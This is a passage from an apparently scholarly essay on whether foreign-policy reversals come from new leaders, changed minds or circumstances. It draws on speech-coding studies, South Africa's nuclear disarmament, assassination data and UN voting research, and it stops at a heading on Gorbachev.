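Aronoff's judgements also depend on her reading of each man. According to *Hawkish leaders and foreign policy* (2025), very few studies have examined empirically what makes a leader a hawk. Operational codes offer a measure other researchers can repeat. Nathan Leites developed the idea in the early 1950s to study the Soviet leadership, and in 1969 Alexander George turned it into ten questions about a leader's beliefs. Five are about the nature of politics, such as whether other actors are friendly or hostile, and five are about how to act, such as whether cooperation or force works better.

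Since the 1990s researchers have used software to answer these questions from the verbs in a leader's speeches. As Yamashiro (2017) explains in *Religious Influences on Crisis Presidential Decision-Making*, the software first identifies whether the subject of a verb is the speaker's own side or someone else. It then scores the verb from −3 to +3. Punishing someone scores −3, threatening −2, opposing −1, supporting +1, promising +2 and rewarding +3. For example, when Jimmy Carter told Americans in January 1980 that Soviet forces had invaded Afghanistan, "invaded" described a hostile act by someone else, so it scores −3.

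The software then combines the values into indices. To measure a leader's view of others, it takes the share of verbs about other actors that are cooperative and subtracts the share that are hostile. If a president describes others as doing 70 cooperative things and 30 hostile ones, the score is 0.70 − 0.30, or +0.40. A score of +1 means the leader described only cooperation, and −1 only hostility. The software applies the same formula to verbs about the leader's own side to measure how cooperative a strategy the leader prefers. A third index measures the leader's sense of control as the share of all these verbs that describe the leader's own side acting.

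In *Stability and Change in Belief Systems*, Renshon (2008) applied this method to George W. Bush's foreign policy speeches from four periods. Yamashiro later repeated the analysis and got the same scores, some of which appear below.

| Period | Speeches | View of others | Optimism about own goals | Own strategy | Sense of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Campaign, 1998 to January 2001 | 4 | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.51 | 0.33 |
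| In office before 11 September 2001 | 6 | 0.51 | 0.29 | 0.53 | 0.33 |
| Six months after the attacks | 15 | 0.21 | 0.06 | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| January to July 2007 | 13 | 0.29 | 0.13 | 0.49 | 0.25 |

Before the September 11 attacks, about three-quarters of the actions Bush attributed to others were cooperative, but in the six months afterwards the share fell to about three-fifths. He also became much less optimistic about achieving his goals. Renshon found that these changes were statistically significant, so they are evidence that a politician's beliefs can change quickly in office.

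Bush's scores are much weaker evidence that leaders learn from failure. The attacks were a shock from outside, and Bush had been president for less than eight months. Most people would call the war in Iraq his failure, and by 2007 it had gone badly for years. Yet Renshon found no significant learning between the months after the attacks and 2007, although Bush's view of others recovered a little and his sense of control fell. In January 2007 Bush sent more troops to Iraq under a new strategy, but the scores suggest that his general beliefs stayed much the same even as his methods changed. With only 13 to 15 speeches in each period, however, Renshon could easily have missed a modest change.

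### What violence taught Israel's leaders

In *Individual Leaders and the State*, Walker, Schafer and Lambert (2025) scored the speeches of three Israeli prime ministers for each quarter, covering Sharon in 2004 and 2005, Ehud Olmert from 2006 to 2009 and Netanyahu from 2009 to 2016. They then compared the scores with the number of terrorist attacks in Israel and the number of people killed.

More violence made the leaders favour more confrontational strategies, but it did not make them describe others as more hostile or reduce their sense of control. Ten more deaths in a quarter went with a fall of about 0.04 in the score for own strategy. This effect is small, about a quarter of the standard deviation among the 130 world leaders in a larger dataset, and was only just statistically significant. The result for the number of attacks was somewhat firmer. Walker and colleagues suggest that Israeli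 leaders already expected attacks and so learned nothing new about their enemies from them.

Distrust predicted leaders' beliefs much better than violence did. More distrustful leaders saw others as more hostile, preferred tougher strategies and felt less in control. This fits the idea that personality affects how people interpret events. But the software measures both distrust and beliefs from what leaders say, so a suspicious speech may raise the score for distrust and lower the score for the view of others. The study also analyses the three men together, so part of the pattern may come from differences between them rather than changes in any one of them.

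Netanyahu scored 0.25 for his view of others, compared with 0.37 for Olmert and 0.39 for Sharon. Aronoff would expect this order, but the gap is modest, since all three were within one standard deviation of the world-leader average of 0.34. The study can't show whether Sharon changed his mind, because it only includes his speeches from June 2004 onward, after he had announced the withdrawal from Gaza.

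Experience may also teach leaders to be less willing to compromise. RUSI's *Bringing the Leader Back In* describes how political psychologists who profiled Vladimir Putin found him fairly cooperative early in his presidency. They noted growing frustration by the time of the war with Georgia in 2008, and he became markedly more hostile towards the United States, NATO and the European Union after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014.

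Failure may also change only a leader's methods. *Trump Is Learning Geopolitics in Real Time* (Nossel, 2026) describes a pattern in which Donald Trump begins with a bold, unconventional approach, reaches a dead end and returns to the methods that experts recommended. Its examples include North Korea, Iran and the war between Israel and Hamas. Most of these shifts would count as programme changes on Hermann's scale. They could still help an advocate who has a conventional proposal ready when the bold approach fails.

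Researchers have begun to apply the method to more kinds of leader. Canbolat (2025), in *Have Middle Eastern Leaders Learned from the Arab Uprisings?*, built a coding scheme for Arabic and used it to compare the beliefs of the leaders of Jordan, Syria and Kuwait before and after the uprisings of 2011. Coding the Arabic directly keeps translators' choice of verbs from affecting the scores.

### Do speeches show what leaders believe?

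Leaders speak to achieve something, so all these scores may reflect their aims as well as their beliefs. After the attacks of 2001, Bush had to prepare the public for war, and he would probably have talked more about hostile acts whatever he believed. Earlier, his score for how he viewed others had risen from 0.37 to 0.51 when he moved from the campaign to the White House, though nothing obvious had happened to make the world look friendlier. Renshon attributes the change to Bush's new role. Becoming president may have changed his beliefs, or he may only have spoken differently because candidates warn about dangers and presidents have to be polite to other governments.

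Yamashiro removed the religious language from Bush's speeches, including references to good and evil, and scored them again. For the six months after the attacks, this raised the score for Bush's view of others only from 0.21 to 0.22 and the score for his preference for cooperation from 0.40 to 0.44, and neither change was statistically significant. The drop in his scores after the attacks therefore did not come from religious phrases, though it could still have come from the rest of what he chose to say in public.

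In one case, researchers could compare a leader's public speeches with private records. After invading Iraq in 2003, American forces found thousands of recordings of Saddam Hussein's private meetings. Saddam comes across as similarly hostile in private and in public. On 13 of 16 comparisons, his public and private scores were on the same side of the average for world leaders. The main difference was that he talked about foreign affairs in less black-and-white terms in private.

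This suggests that public speeches can distinguish a hostile leader from a cooperative one. But Saddam's scores combine remarks from more than two decades, so we can't use them to tell whether a change in his public language in a given year reflected a change in what he thought.

When a leader's speeches are doubtful evidence of what he believes, his actions can help. Aronoff checks whether a leader has sacrificed something for a belief, which is useful because people rarely make large sacrifices for beliefs they only pretend to hold. But this test works better for leaders who refuse to change, like Shamir, than for those who convert. A leader who reverses policy when voters, allies and events all favour the reversal may gain from it, which makes his sincerity hard to test. Sharon did make large sacrifices to leave Gaza, but these show only that he badly wanted to leave and don't explain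 his reasons.

### The leaders who failed and did not learn

The other main objection is that scholars study converts because they converted. Anyone writing a book about Peres is bound to find traits that could explain why he changed, but there may be many other open-minded politicians who lived through the same failures and kept their views. Grobman notes that Ziv recognises some hard-liners who did not change, and a few dovish leaders who decided in office that force was the only option. Aronoff includes two clear non-converts. The studies of speeches avoid part of the problem, since Renshon did not choose Bush for having reversed a policy, and Walker and colleagues included quiet quarters as well as violent ones. But both studies measure changes in belief, not how often those changes lead to a reversal.

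This evidence can't show what share of leaders change their minds when a policy fails. To find out, researchers would have to start with failed policies and follow every leader responsible for one, including those who lost office before they had time to learn from the failure. Elections make the share harder to estimate, because voters may remove the leaders whose policies are failing.

The Oslo Accords came from both a new leader and a change of mind, so the two explanations are easy to confuse. Like Nixon's opening to China, the accords followed a change of leader. Israel signed them 14 months after Rabin replaced Shamir, who had shown no sign of changing his position. But Rabin had come to office promising not to talk to the PLO, so he had to change his position too.

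## The case that circumstances decide, whoever leads

If Rabin turned to the PLO only because he had no alternative, any Israeli prime minister who wanted an agreement would have ended up talking to it, whatever he believed. Shamir did not want an agreement, but he lost office.

The third view is that reversals come from circumstances such as military defeat, economic decline or the disappearance of a threat. Byman and Pollack, who reject this view, say its supporters believe that the international system, domestic politics and institutions "drown out the small voices of individual leaders".

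The view's main strength is that it can explain the evidence for both of its rivals. Suppose a country can no longer afford a policy. A leader who notices will change course, and scholars will say the leader learned from failure. A leader who doesn't notice will do badly and lose office to someone who promises a change, and scholars will credit the successor. In both cases the lack of money caused the reversal, and turnover and conversion were only two ways for it to happen. Scholars argue over Soviet economic decline in these terms.

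If circumstances decide policy, leaders with opposed beliefs should act alike when they face the same situation. The American withdrawal from Afghanistan is a fair example, since Trump and Biden both pursued it but agreed on little else. Reversals should also come soon after circumstances change. But supporters of this view rarely specify how soon, and an explanation that allows for any delay can fit almost any case. The war in Korea strained the Soviet economy while Stalin was alive, yet only his successors decided to end it.

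### How the selection effect works

A failing war can bring down a leader and also force a change of policy, so selection effects can make new leaders look important even when they have no influence. A party tired of the war will also prefer a successor who wants to end it. That leader then brings new beliefs as well as a new policy, which makes the selection effect harder to spot.

The table uses invented numbers for 1,000 years of government. Each year, a government has a 20% chance of reversing a failing policy and a 1% chance of reversing one that is going well. These chances are the same for new and sitting leaders. But leaders lose office in 40% of the years when the policy is failing and in 11% of the others.

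| State of the policy | Years with a new leader | Reversals in them | Years with the same leader | Reversals in them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failing | 40 | 8 | 60 | 12 |
| Going well | 100 | 1 | 800 | 8 |
| Total | 140 | 9 | 860 | 20 |

New leaders make no difference to whether a government reverses policy. Governments do reverse policy more often in years with a new leader (6.4%) than in years without one (2.3%), but only because new leaders so often take over when a policy is failing.

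A researcher who compared failing years only with other failing years would find the same 20% chance in both groups. Scholars try to make this comparison by controlling for battlefield losses or economic growth, but they can control only for what they can measure. A leader's colleagues may know that the treasury is nearly empty or that the generals have lost faith in the war, and act on that knowledge before the problem appears in any dataset.

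Selection can also hide the influence of new leaders. If flexible leaders stay in office by changing a failing policy, their reversals count as the work of incumbents. Stubborn leaders lose office, so nobody sees how long they would have kept the policy going.

### South Africa gives up its bombs

South Africa is the only country that has built its own nuclear weapons and then destroyed them all. Its white-minority government began the programme in the 1970s, when Portugal's empire in southern Africa was collapsing and Cuban troops were arriving in Angola with Soviet support. According to van Wyk and Möser (2019), in *1989 in South(ern) Africa*, the government planned to reveal the bombs secretly to the United States and other countries in a crisis, hoping that they would intervene. If that failed, it would announce the bombs publicly and perhaps test one, but it did not plan to use them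 in war. By 1989 it had six bombs and was building a seventh.

The threat and the leader then changed at almost the same time. On 22 December 1988 South Africa, Angola and Cuba settled their war, agreeing that Cuban troops would leave Angola and that Namibia, which South Africa ruled, would become independent. Less than four weeks later, parliament learned that President P. W. Botha had suffered a stroke. He gave up the leadership of the National Party, and its members of parliament narrowly chose F. W. de Klerk over the finance minister, Barend du Plessis, to replace him. Botha resigned as president in August 1989 and de Klerk took over. In September de Klerk told a small group of ministers and officials that South Africa would dismantle its nuclear weapons and join the Non-Proliferation Treaty. He ended the programme in November and gave the final order to dismantle the bombs in February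 1990.

There is little sign of a selection effect in this succession. The settlement in Angola did not cause Botha's stroke, and the party's MPs can hardly have chosen de Klerk to disarm, since very few people knew about the weapons and he had a reputation as a conservative. But the settlement and the change of leader came at nearly the same time, so the dates alone can't show which one led to the reversal.

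Many accounts of de Klerk's decision emphasise changed circumstances. NTI, an organisation that works to reduce nuclear dangers, attributes it to the Cuban withdrawal from Angola, Namibian independence and the Soviet collapse. Of these, only the settlement in Angola came early enough to explain the decision. De Klerk announced his intention to his colleagues two months before the Berlin Wall fell, while Namibia became independent in March 1990 and the Soviet Union dissolved in December 1991. He could, however, already see that Moscow was becoming less willing to support South Africa's enemies.

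The new situation also weakened the programme's defenders. In September 1988 the state arms company, Armscor, still wanted to develop the weapons further. By the end of 1989 it had lost interest and saw better prospects in other projects. De Klerk told Möser in 2017 that the changed situation had left possible opponents without arguments, and he remembered nobody arguing forcefully against him.

P. W. Botha, however, had kept the programme going under heavy pressure. *I at Least Want to Be Guilty*, a book chapter on attempts to coerce South Africa, describes a review that he and his senior ministers held in September 1985, when sanctions were hurting the economy. They kept the plan for seven weapons and approved a new laboratory. Two years later, when the International Atomic Energy Agency was about to consider suspending South Africa, Botha announced he was willing to negotiate about joining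 the treaty. The agency put off its decision, but his government went on paying for weapons facilities, so the announcement was at most a tactical adjustment.

This record doesn't show what Botha would have done after the settlement. In 1985 Cuban troops were still in Angola, and for most of 1989 he was ill and nobody was sure who would make the decision.

The foreign minister, Pik Botha, later said that he had urged both presidents to dismantle the weapons. An unsigned memorandum from his department, dated September 1988, three months before the settlement, supports his account. It raised the question of whom South Africa could use such a weapon against in so thinly populated a region, and noted that the weapons had not stopped sanctions or attacks by the African National Congress (ANC), the main movement fighting apartheid. The case for disarmament therefore existed before the threat receded.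 P. W. Botha did not act on it, while de Klerk did almost at once, though he had the advantage of the settlement.

De Klerk may not have needed persuading. The FW de Klerk Foundation's *On the 30th anniversary of decision to dismantle nuclear programme* (2023) says he had never really accepted the reasons for the weapons. If so, he brought a different belief into office rather than changing his mind there. But he and his foundation had good reason to tell the story this way once the decision had won praise abroad. Transcend's *Forget the Libya Model* says P. W. Botha railed against de Klerk for ending the programme, which suggests Botha would have kept it. The article is not very reliable on this history, though. It also says nobody had ever discussed dismantlement, which is hard to reconcile with the foreign ministry's memorandum.

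The book chapter gives a different circumstance as the immediate cause, the approaching end of apartheid. On this account, white leaders destroyed the bombs so that an ANC-led government would not inherit them. MacKinnon (2025), in *Robin E. Möser. Disarming Apartheid*, notes that Möser found no evidence for this motive in the archives or his interviews. Möser's article with van Wyk does quote one official who had it, the intelligence chief Niel Barnard. But even if the whole government shared Barnard's motive, de Klerk himself had decided to negotiate the end of apartheid.

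De Klerk thought he still had time. In December 1989, after a briefing on the damage from sanctions, he told his cabinet that "we can hold out for another ten or fifteen years". He wanted to negotiate before pressure forced him to yield. Earlier that year the CIA had also judged that no change was imminent. Circumstances had made the old policy costly, but a president who wanted to keep it for several more years probably could have.

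*The Rise and Fall of the South African Bomb* (Liberman 2001) drew on dozens of interviews with people who had made nuclear policy. Liberman found that security threats could explain the timing of the main decisions, but that politicians played the decisive part in them. He concluded that he could not tell from the case which theory was right. The settlement in Angola probably made disarmament much easier, and de Klerk quickly took the opportunity.

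### Leaders who died and leaders who survived

Researchers can compare many countries where chance decided whether the leader stayed, since they can't observe one country under two leaders at once. *Hit or Miss?* (Jones and Olken, 2007) does this by studying assassination attempts.

Comparing murdered leaders with all other leaders would be misleading, because assassins don't choose their targets at random. A country at war has more than twice the usual risk of an attempt on its leader, and autocrats face about 30% more risk than democratic leaders. The conditions that lead to an attempt might also change policy. But once someone has fired a gun or set off a bomb, the leader's survival depends largely on luck. In 1939 Hitler left a Munich beer hall 13 minutes before a bomb went off, because bad weather had stopped him from flying and he had to catch a train. The Ugandan ruler Idi Amin survived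 in 1976 when a grenade bounced off his chest. Leaders who survived can therefore serve as a control group for those who died.

Jones and Olken searched the archives of three American newspapers for assassination attempts on national leaders between 1875 and 2004, leaving out coups, as well as plots that never led to an attack. They found 298 attempts, 59 of which killed the leader, and based their main comparison on the 251 in which the attacker actually used the weapon. Then they checked whether successful and failed attempts had differed in the year before the attack. Of eight characteristics, including democracy, war and the leader's age and time in office, only population differed significantly, and one such difference among eight could easily arise by chance.

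The results compare countries whose leader died with countries whose leader survived.

| Outcome | Difference when the leader died |
|---|---|
| An autocracy has become a democracy one year later | 13 percentage points more likely |
| An autocracy has become a democracy ten years later | 19 points more likely |
| A democracy changes its type of government | No difference |
| A war with over 1,000 battle deaths continues | 25 points less likely |
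| A smaller conflict intensifies | 33 points more likely |
| A new war begins | No difference |

The results for autocracies are hard to reconcile with the idea that circumstances decide everything. The two groups of countries were in similar situations, yet their institutions developed differently depending on whether the autocrat survived. But the murder of a democratic leader had no such effect. Jones and Olken suggest that elected leaders have less power to change institutions because voters, legislatures and courts constrain them.

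The results for war are much less certain. The finding on large wars was marginally significant, and it disappeared when Jones and Olken looked only at the years after 1945, which contain few such wars. The finding on smaller conflicts comes entirely from those years and also rests on few cases. The intensity of a war can change without a reversal in policy.

The differences may also come partly from the attacks that failed. An autocrat who survives an attack may crack down on the opposition, which would make the countries with murdered leaders look more democratic by comparison. To check this, Jones and Olken compared both groups with similar years in which nobody attacked the leader. Most of the difference seemed to come from the deaths. But this check doesn't rely on chance in the way that comparing successful and failed attacks does. If assassins tend to strike in autocracies that are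 already liberalising, for example, some of those countries would have become democracies anyway.

### From assassinations to ordinary succession

Most leaders leave office through elections, party contests or retirement, and the assassination results may not apply to them. Only the old leader's death depended on chance, and the successor still came to power under the pressures of the moment. In an ordinary succession, those pressures may also determine whether and when the old leader goes. The study therefore can't separate the winner's effect on policy after an election from the effect of the conditions that produced the victory.

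A murder may also change a country in ways that a resignation does not, for example by frightening the ruling group or provoking its supporters. Jones and Olken found that institutions also became more likely to change after autocrats died naturally or by accident, but the effect was much smaller and appeared only in the most extreme autocracies. Some of the 13-point difference may therefore come from the violence rather than the change of leader. An election would probably have a smaller effect, if any.

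### Does outside pressure cancel the effect of a new leader?

Another way to test the third view is to ask whether new leaders matter less in countries with less freedom to act. Mattes, Leeds and Carroll (2015), in *Leadership Turnover and Foreign Policy Change*, linked changes of leader to shifts in voting at the United Nations. DiLorenzo and Rooney (2020), in *International Constraints, Political Turnover, and Voting Consistency in the United Nations*, asked whether international pressure could cancel this effect. They considered three kinds of pressure: a country's security environment, its socialisation by other states, and its economic dependence.

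Their statistical model allowed the effect of a new support base to vary with outside pressure. A new support base might make a country's votes much less consistent when the country is secure and economically independent. If circumstances decide policy, the same change should have little effect on a country that faces a dangerous rival or depends on a large trading partner.

DiLorenzo and Rooney found that many kinds of international pressure were associated with more consistent voting, but they found only limited evidence that pressure weakened the effect of a new support base. Both international pressure and a leader's support base seem to matter, and a country under heavy pressure can still change its votes when different groups come to power at home.

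However, the test covers a fairly easy kind of change. A government loses little by switching its vote on a General Assembly resolution, and most of these resolutions are not binding. Outside pressure might limit new leaders much more when they want to leave an alliance or give up a weapon. The test also does not rule out a selection effect.

### What someone else would have done

Jervis (2013), in *Do Leaders Matter and How Would We Know?*, was fairly sceptical of the growing research on leaders. The question of how we would know is the harder of the two, because saying that a leader mattered means saying that someone else, in the same office at the same time, would have acted differently.

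An article on the political science site Good Authority suggests that leaders are interchangeable when a decision is routine or when, in Jervis's phrase, the "room is on fire" and anyone would respond the same way. Leaders have more influence between these extremes, where several courses of action are reasonable. South Africa in 1989 seems to be such a case, since de Klerk believed he could hold out for another ten years or more.

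The answer also depends on which other leader we compare de Klerk with. If a healthy P. W. Botha would have kept the bombs, the change of leader mattered. But du Plessis, who almost won the party leadership, might have dismantled them too. As finance minister he knew what sanctions were costing, and he would have inherited the same settlement in Angola and the same foreign minister. In that case, dismantling the bombs required a new leader, but not de Klerk in particular.

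## How much policy moves when the leader changes

South Africa is only one case, and scholars study it because it gave up its nuclear bombs. Mattes, Leeds and Carroll's study of voting at the United Nations also includes changes of leader after which little happened. They analysed 7,049 state-years (one country in one year), covering 165 countries from 1946 to 2008.

### Which new leaders have new backers

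They expected policy to move most when a new leader had a new support base. They identified these leaders with CHISOLS (Change in Source of Leader Support), the dataset that Mattes, Leeds and Matsumura (2016) introduced. Its first version covered 2,412 leaders in 169 countries between 1919 and 2008, according to Rice University's *New data provides insight into foreign-policy changes during leadership transition* (2016).

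Under the coding rules summarised in *Arming the new Sheriff in Town* (Mehrl 2025), a new leader in a democracy has a new support base if he or she comes from a different party. In an autocracy, power has to pass from one ruling clique or regime to another, so a prince who succeeds his father keeps the old base, as does a general who replaces another in the same junta. According to QoG's *Number of SOLS changes in the year*, a new base also has to hold power for more than 30 days, so coups that collapse within weeks don't count.

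About half of all leader changes bring in a new support base. Democracies change leaders roughly twice as often as other countries. Leaders changed in 21% of democratic state-years, or about once every five years, and in 11% of non-democratic state-years, or about once every nine years.

### Movement in UN votes

General Assembly votes are convenient evidence because each year almost every government votes on many of the same resolutions. Mattes, Leeds and Carroll used these votes to estimate each country's position, placing governments that usually vote alike close together. They then measured how far each country moved from one year to the next.

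They analysed the logarithm of this distance, so a coefficient of *b* means that the movement is *e*^*b* times as large. For example, a coefficient of 0.34 multiplies the movement by *e*^0.34, an increase of about 40%.

In non-democracies, policy moved about 40% more when the new leader had a different support base from the predecessor's. In democracies the increase was about 7% and was not statistically significant, so the true effect could be zero. There was no clear effect when the successor kept the predecessor's support base.

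The 40% increase is relative to a country's usual movement, which may be small. If a government's position normally shifts by 5 points a year, a new support base would raise the shift to 7. The new support base may not cause all of the increase, since coups and revolutions often follow crises that would have changed policy anyway.

### Why most movement happens under sitting leaders

The table applies these estimates to 1,000 state-years of each kind. It assumes that half of leader changes bring in a new support base, and sets movement in all other years at 1.

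| | Democracies | Non-democracies |
|---|---|---|
| Years with no change of leader | 790 | 890 |
| Years with a new leader and the old support base | 105 | 55 |
| Years with a new leader and a new support base | 105 | 55 |
| Movement in a year with a new support base | 1.07 | 1.40 |
| Total movement over 1,000 years | 1,007 | 1,022 |
| Share of movement in years with no change of leader | 78% | 87% |
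| Share of movement that new support bases add | 0.7% | 2.2% |

Most years have no turnover, so sitting leaders account for most of the policy movement, even in non-democracies, where a new support base has the larger effect. Sitting leaders would still account for 85% of the movement if we assumed that every new leader in a non-democracy brought in a new base.

These shares can't show whether leaders changed their minds, because votes don't reveal beliefs. A sitting leader may shift a country's votes because a trading partner asked for it or because a war has broken out next door.

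Much of the movement may not reflect a change of policy. The Assembly votes on different resolutions each year, so a country can appear to move because the resolutions changed. These small errors do not cancel out, because the measure adds up the size of each shift and ignores its direction. A country that shifts one point towards the United States and then one point back counts as having moved two points, even though it ended where it began.

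The last row of the table is more useful for comparing countries. Democracies replace their leaders more often, but leaders with new support bases add less policy change there over time because each replacement changes policy so little.

### Alliances, sanctions and trade

UN votes range from human rights to the organisation's budget, and few bear directly on a country's security. In *Domestic Interests, Democracy, and Foreign Policy Change*, Leeds and Mattes (2022) therefore compared UN voting with military alliances, economic sanctions and trade. In voting, alliances and sanctions, a new support base changed policy less in democracies than elsewhere. In trade, it made change more likely in both democracies and non-democracies.

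They give two reasons why democracies are steadier. First, a candidate who needs a majority has to appeal to many of the same people as the last winner did, so even a leader from the rival party has limited reason to change course. Second, more people may have to agree to a change in policy. For example, a new prime minister may need the agreement of ministers and a parliament before leaving an alliance, whereas a new dictator may need to persuade only a few generals.

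Trade is harder to explain in this way, since democratic leaders also need parliaments to approve trade agreements. Perhaps the groups behind a new leader care more about trade because it affects their incomes. But the evidence on trade is mixed. Rosendorff and Smith (2015) studied disputes at the World Trade Organization and found that leader turnover greatly raised the risk of a dispute in autocracies but not in democracies, where it may even have lowered the risk. A formal dispute differs from a change in how much two countries trade, so both findings could be right.

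Leeds and Mattes concluded that democracies' foreign policies are at least as stable as those of other countries. In Rice University's *New Rice book*, Leeds explained that sanctions and threats are less effective when a country changes course with every election, because an adversary that expects the next president to lift the sanctions can wait.

She also mentioned Brexit and Donald Trump's foreign policy as possible exceptions, and said the book discusses how political polarisation may affect the pattern. By her argument, polarisation should make turnover matter more, because when two parties share few supporters, a change of party brings in groups with more distinct demands. The data run only to 2018, and averages over a century may understate how much an American election can now change policy.

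### Arms orders

Mehrl studied an outcome closer to security policy, the weapons that governments order from abroad. He expected a country with a new leader to order less from its existing suppliers, because those suppliers can't be sure what the leader will do with the weapons, and new leaders often change the policies that made their countries safe customers. He expected orders to fall most where the leader had a new support base and faced few institutional limits.

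His data cover orders for major weapons from 1950 to 2022. He paired each country with the suppliers it had ordered weapons from in a recent five-year period. Myanmar, for example, had 11 such suppliers in 2022, out of a possible 188. For each pair and year, he recorded whether the country had placed any orders. His main models compared the years after a change of leader with other years for the same pair, and controlled for wealth, military spending, armed conflict and other conditions.

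A change of leader had no statistically significant effect in any of the four versions of Mehrl's basic test. A new support base had a significant effect in only one version, where it lowered the chance of an order by about 1.5 percentage points. Mehrl judged this negligible, because even the largest effect within the margin of error was below the usual threshold for an effect worth attention.

He then looked separately at autocracies, at the most personal dictatorships, and at each country's largest suppliers, and again found little. The few results that just reached significance came from countries that were not autocracies or not personal dictatorships. Mattes, Leeds and Carroll found the opposite in UN votes, where non-democracies moved more.

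Mehrl suggests that suppliers keep selling because a new leader might change course. Arms sales give a supplier influence, which it would lose by stopping just when it may need that influence most. China, for example, kept supplying Myanmar after the army seized power in February 2021. Israel, the Netherlands, South Korea and Vietnam had taken part in arms deals with Myanmar in the five years before the coup, but Mehrl's sources do not list them as suppliers since.

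The result does not show that new leaders keep security policy unchanged. An arms order needs the consent of both governments, so it is weak evidence of what the new leader wanted. A leader who has turned against a supplier's foreign policy may still need its weapons because the army already uses them. But a new leader's freedom to change policy also depends on other governments, which may work hard to preserve the old relationship.

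### New leaders and the end of wars

Turnover can also make policy more aggressive. Mehrl cites several studies in which new leaders faced a higher risk of international conflict. New leaders want a reputation for resolve, and their opponents want to find out how much they have. But Jones and Olken found that assassinations did not make new wars more likely, so this risk may depend on how the previous leader left.

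The same research tradition links new leaders to the end of ongoing wars. Quiroz Flores (2012), in *A Competing Risks Model of War Termination and Leader Change*, objected that researchers had assumed the causes of leader turnover were unrelated to the course of the war. He tested this assumption by modelling the leader's departure and the end of the war together, so that the same hidden conditions could affect both.

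He divided countries by how many supporters a leader needs to stay in power. A change of leader never made the end of a war more likely in countries where leaders need many supporters, which are mostly democracies, and never made it less likely where they need few, which are mostly autocracies. The second finding is limited, since "never less likely" includes cases where the new leader made no difference, but it supports his conclusion that turnover is more likely to end a war in an autocracy than in a democracy.

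The Korean War and Nixon's slow exit from Vietnam both fit this pattern fairly well. In Korea, Stalin's successors turned to peace sooner than Eisenhower did.

Croco's results on culpability seem harder to reconcile with his. But she counted some new leaders as culpable, so an estimate that combines all new leaders may miss an effect that only some of them have.

Quiroz Flores also found that a change of leader has less effect on whether a war ends the longer the war has gone on. Long wars were less likely to end in any given period, whoever led.

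A sitting leader may get some of the benefit of turnover by replacing someone else. In *Solving the Decider's Dilemma*, Quiroz Flores, Bäck and colleagues (2017) began with a simple comparison of 271 cases of a country at war between 1849 and 2003. After two years, about 25% of the wars under culpable leaders were still going on, compared with about 15% under other leaders. They argued that a culpable leader can escape by blaming the foreign minister for failing to get good terms, appointing a new one and then accepting defeat.

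Researchers using records of thousands of foreign ministers found that replacing the minister shortened wars that ended in defeat. They did not test the other half of the argument, that voters or colleagues then treat the leader more kindly. The replacement may also result from the decision to give in rather than cause it, since a leader who has already decided may want a new minister to negotiate the terms. Either way, the leader need not have changed any underlying belief, so this looks more like tactical adjustment than conversion.

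### Abandoned nuclear programmes

Giving up a nuclear weapons programme is usually a clearer reversal than a change in votes or arms orders. Rupal Mehta, a political scientist, traced every country that had begun nuclear weapons activities, so she could compare those that stopped with those that carried on. She wrote in Good Authority's *Why did Iran make a nuclear deal now* that 27 of the 36 had stopped.

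In *Delaying doomsday*, Mehta (2020) argues that new leaders are only part of the reason countries give up nuclear weapons programs, and that most of the countries that stopped did so after the United States offered them incentives. In her account, rewards and penalties work best together, backed by the possibility of military force. She found them especially effective during changes of leader, which her chapter *Theory of Nuclear Reversal* treats as a condition that affects how well an offer works.

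Her reasoning resembles Croco's. A leader who spent years defending a weapons programme would lose face by trading it away, while a successor can accept the same deal and present it as a fresh start. If this is right, a new leader may do little without an offer, and a good offer to the old leader may fail. That would give outsiders another reason to prepare proposals before a succession, though the arms suppliers Mehrl discusses may use the same moment to keep policy unchanged.

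American officials may also make better offers to new leaders who look willing to deal, though those leaders might have stopped their programmes for less. Mehta's statistics may not rule this out. *Delaying Doomsday*, a review of her book in Strategic Studies Quarterly, criticises the book for recording only whether sanctions existed. Sanctions on a few officials then count the same as sanctions on whole industries, so the data would not show a change in severity after a new leader took over. The reviewer, Vivek Thangam, also points out that fear of attack is one reason governments want nuclear weapons. The threat of force might therefore start some programmes as well as end others.

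Whether researchers attribute a policy change to a new leader can depend on whom they count as the leader. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in 2015, two years after Hassan Rouhani became president. But Ali Khamenei, whom Mehta describes as Iran's most powerful political authority, had been supreme leader since 1989. Researchers who track the presidency would therefore attribute the agreement to a new leader, while those who track the supreme leader would attribute it to an incumbent. In either case, the agreement is weak evidence that a leader changed his mind, since Khamenei was publicly pessimistic about reaching a deal.

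### Successors from the same party

The choice of whom to count matters even more for support bases. Gorbachev succeeded Konstantin Chernenko as head of the Soviet Communist Party in March 1985. Under the CHISOLS rules, this should count as a new leader with the old support base, because power stayed with the same ruling party. Describing the Soviet Union as a mixture of party and personal rule would not change this. According to QoG's *Whether the state is a single-party regime in the year*, the dataset puts such mixtures in the same category as pure single-party regimes.

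Gorbachev therefore belongs to the group in which Mattes, Leeds and Carroll found no clear effect. So do Stalin's successors and de Klerk, who led the National Party as P. W. Botha had before him. Eisenhower, Nixon and Rabin each came from a different party than their predecessor, so they count as leaders with new support bases. Someone relying only on the statistics would have expected little policy change from Gorbachev or de Klerk.

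The coding may still be right, because the groups that kept these leaders in power may have stayed the same. But the dataset does not measure beliefs. Mehrl used it too, and Rosendorff and Smith thank Leeds and Mattes for sharing their data, so their studies are not fully independent tests, and each may miss the same kind of leader.

Tracking Stanley's governing coalition would capture some of these cases, such as Moscow in 1953, when that smaller group changed but the party did not. But researchers would have to judge who really made policy in each country and year, which is much harder than checking the leader's party.

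An average can also hide a rare but very large change. Suppose 100 leaders take over from colleagues in the same ruling party. In 99 cases the country's UN votes move as much as usual, and in one they move ten times as much. Because the study averages logarithms, the large change adds only 0.023 to the average (the natural logarithm of 10, divided by 100). That is an increase of about 2% in movement after such successions, far too small for a study of this kind to distinguish from chance.

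"No clear effect" therefore doesn't rule out a small chance of a dramatic reversal. Conversely, the 40% figure for non-democracies could come from many governments that each changed a few votes, with no reversal among them. To estimate the chance of a reversal, researchers would have to decide in advance how large a change in alliances, wars or weapons programmes counts as one.

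## Gorbachev: new leader, changed mind or forced hand

The Soviet reversal under Gorbachev is an example of the rare, very large change that an average can hide. He took over from a colleague in the same ruling party, and within five years the Soviet Union had given up its four-decade confrontation with the West. Supporters of all three explanations cite him, because he was a new leader, seems to have changed his mind in office, and inherited an economy in serious trouble.

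### From the succession to the fall of the Berlin Wall

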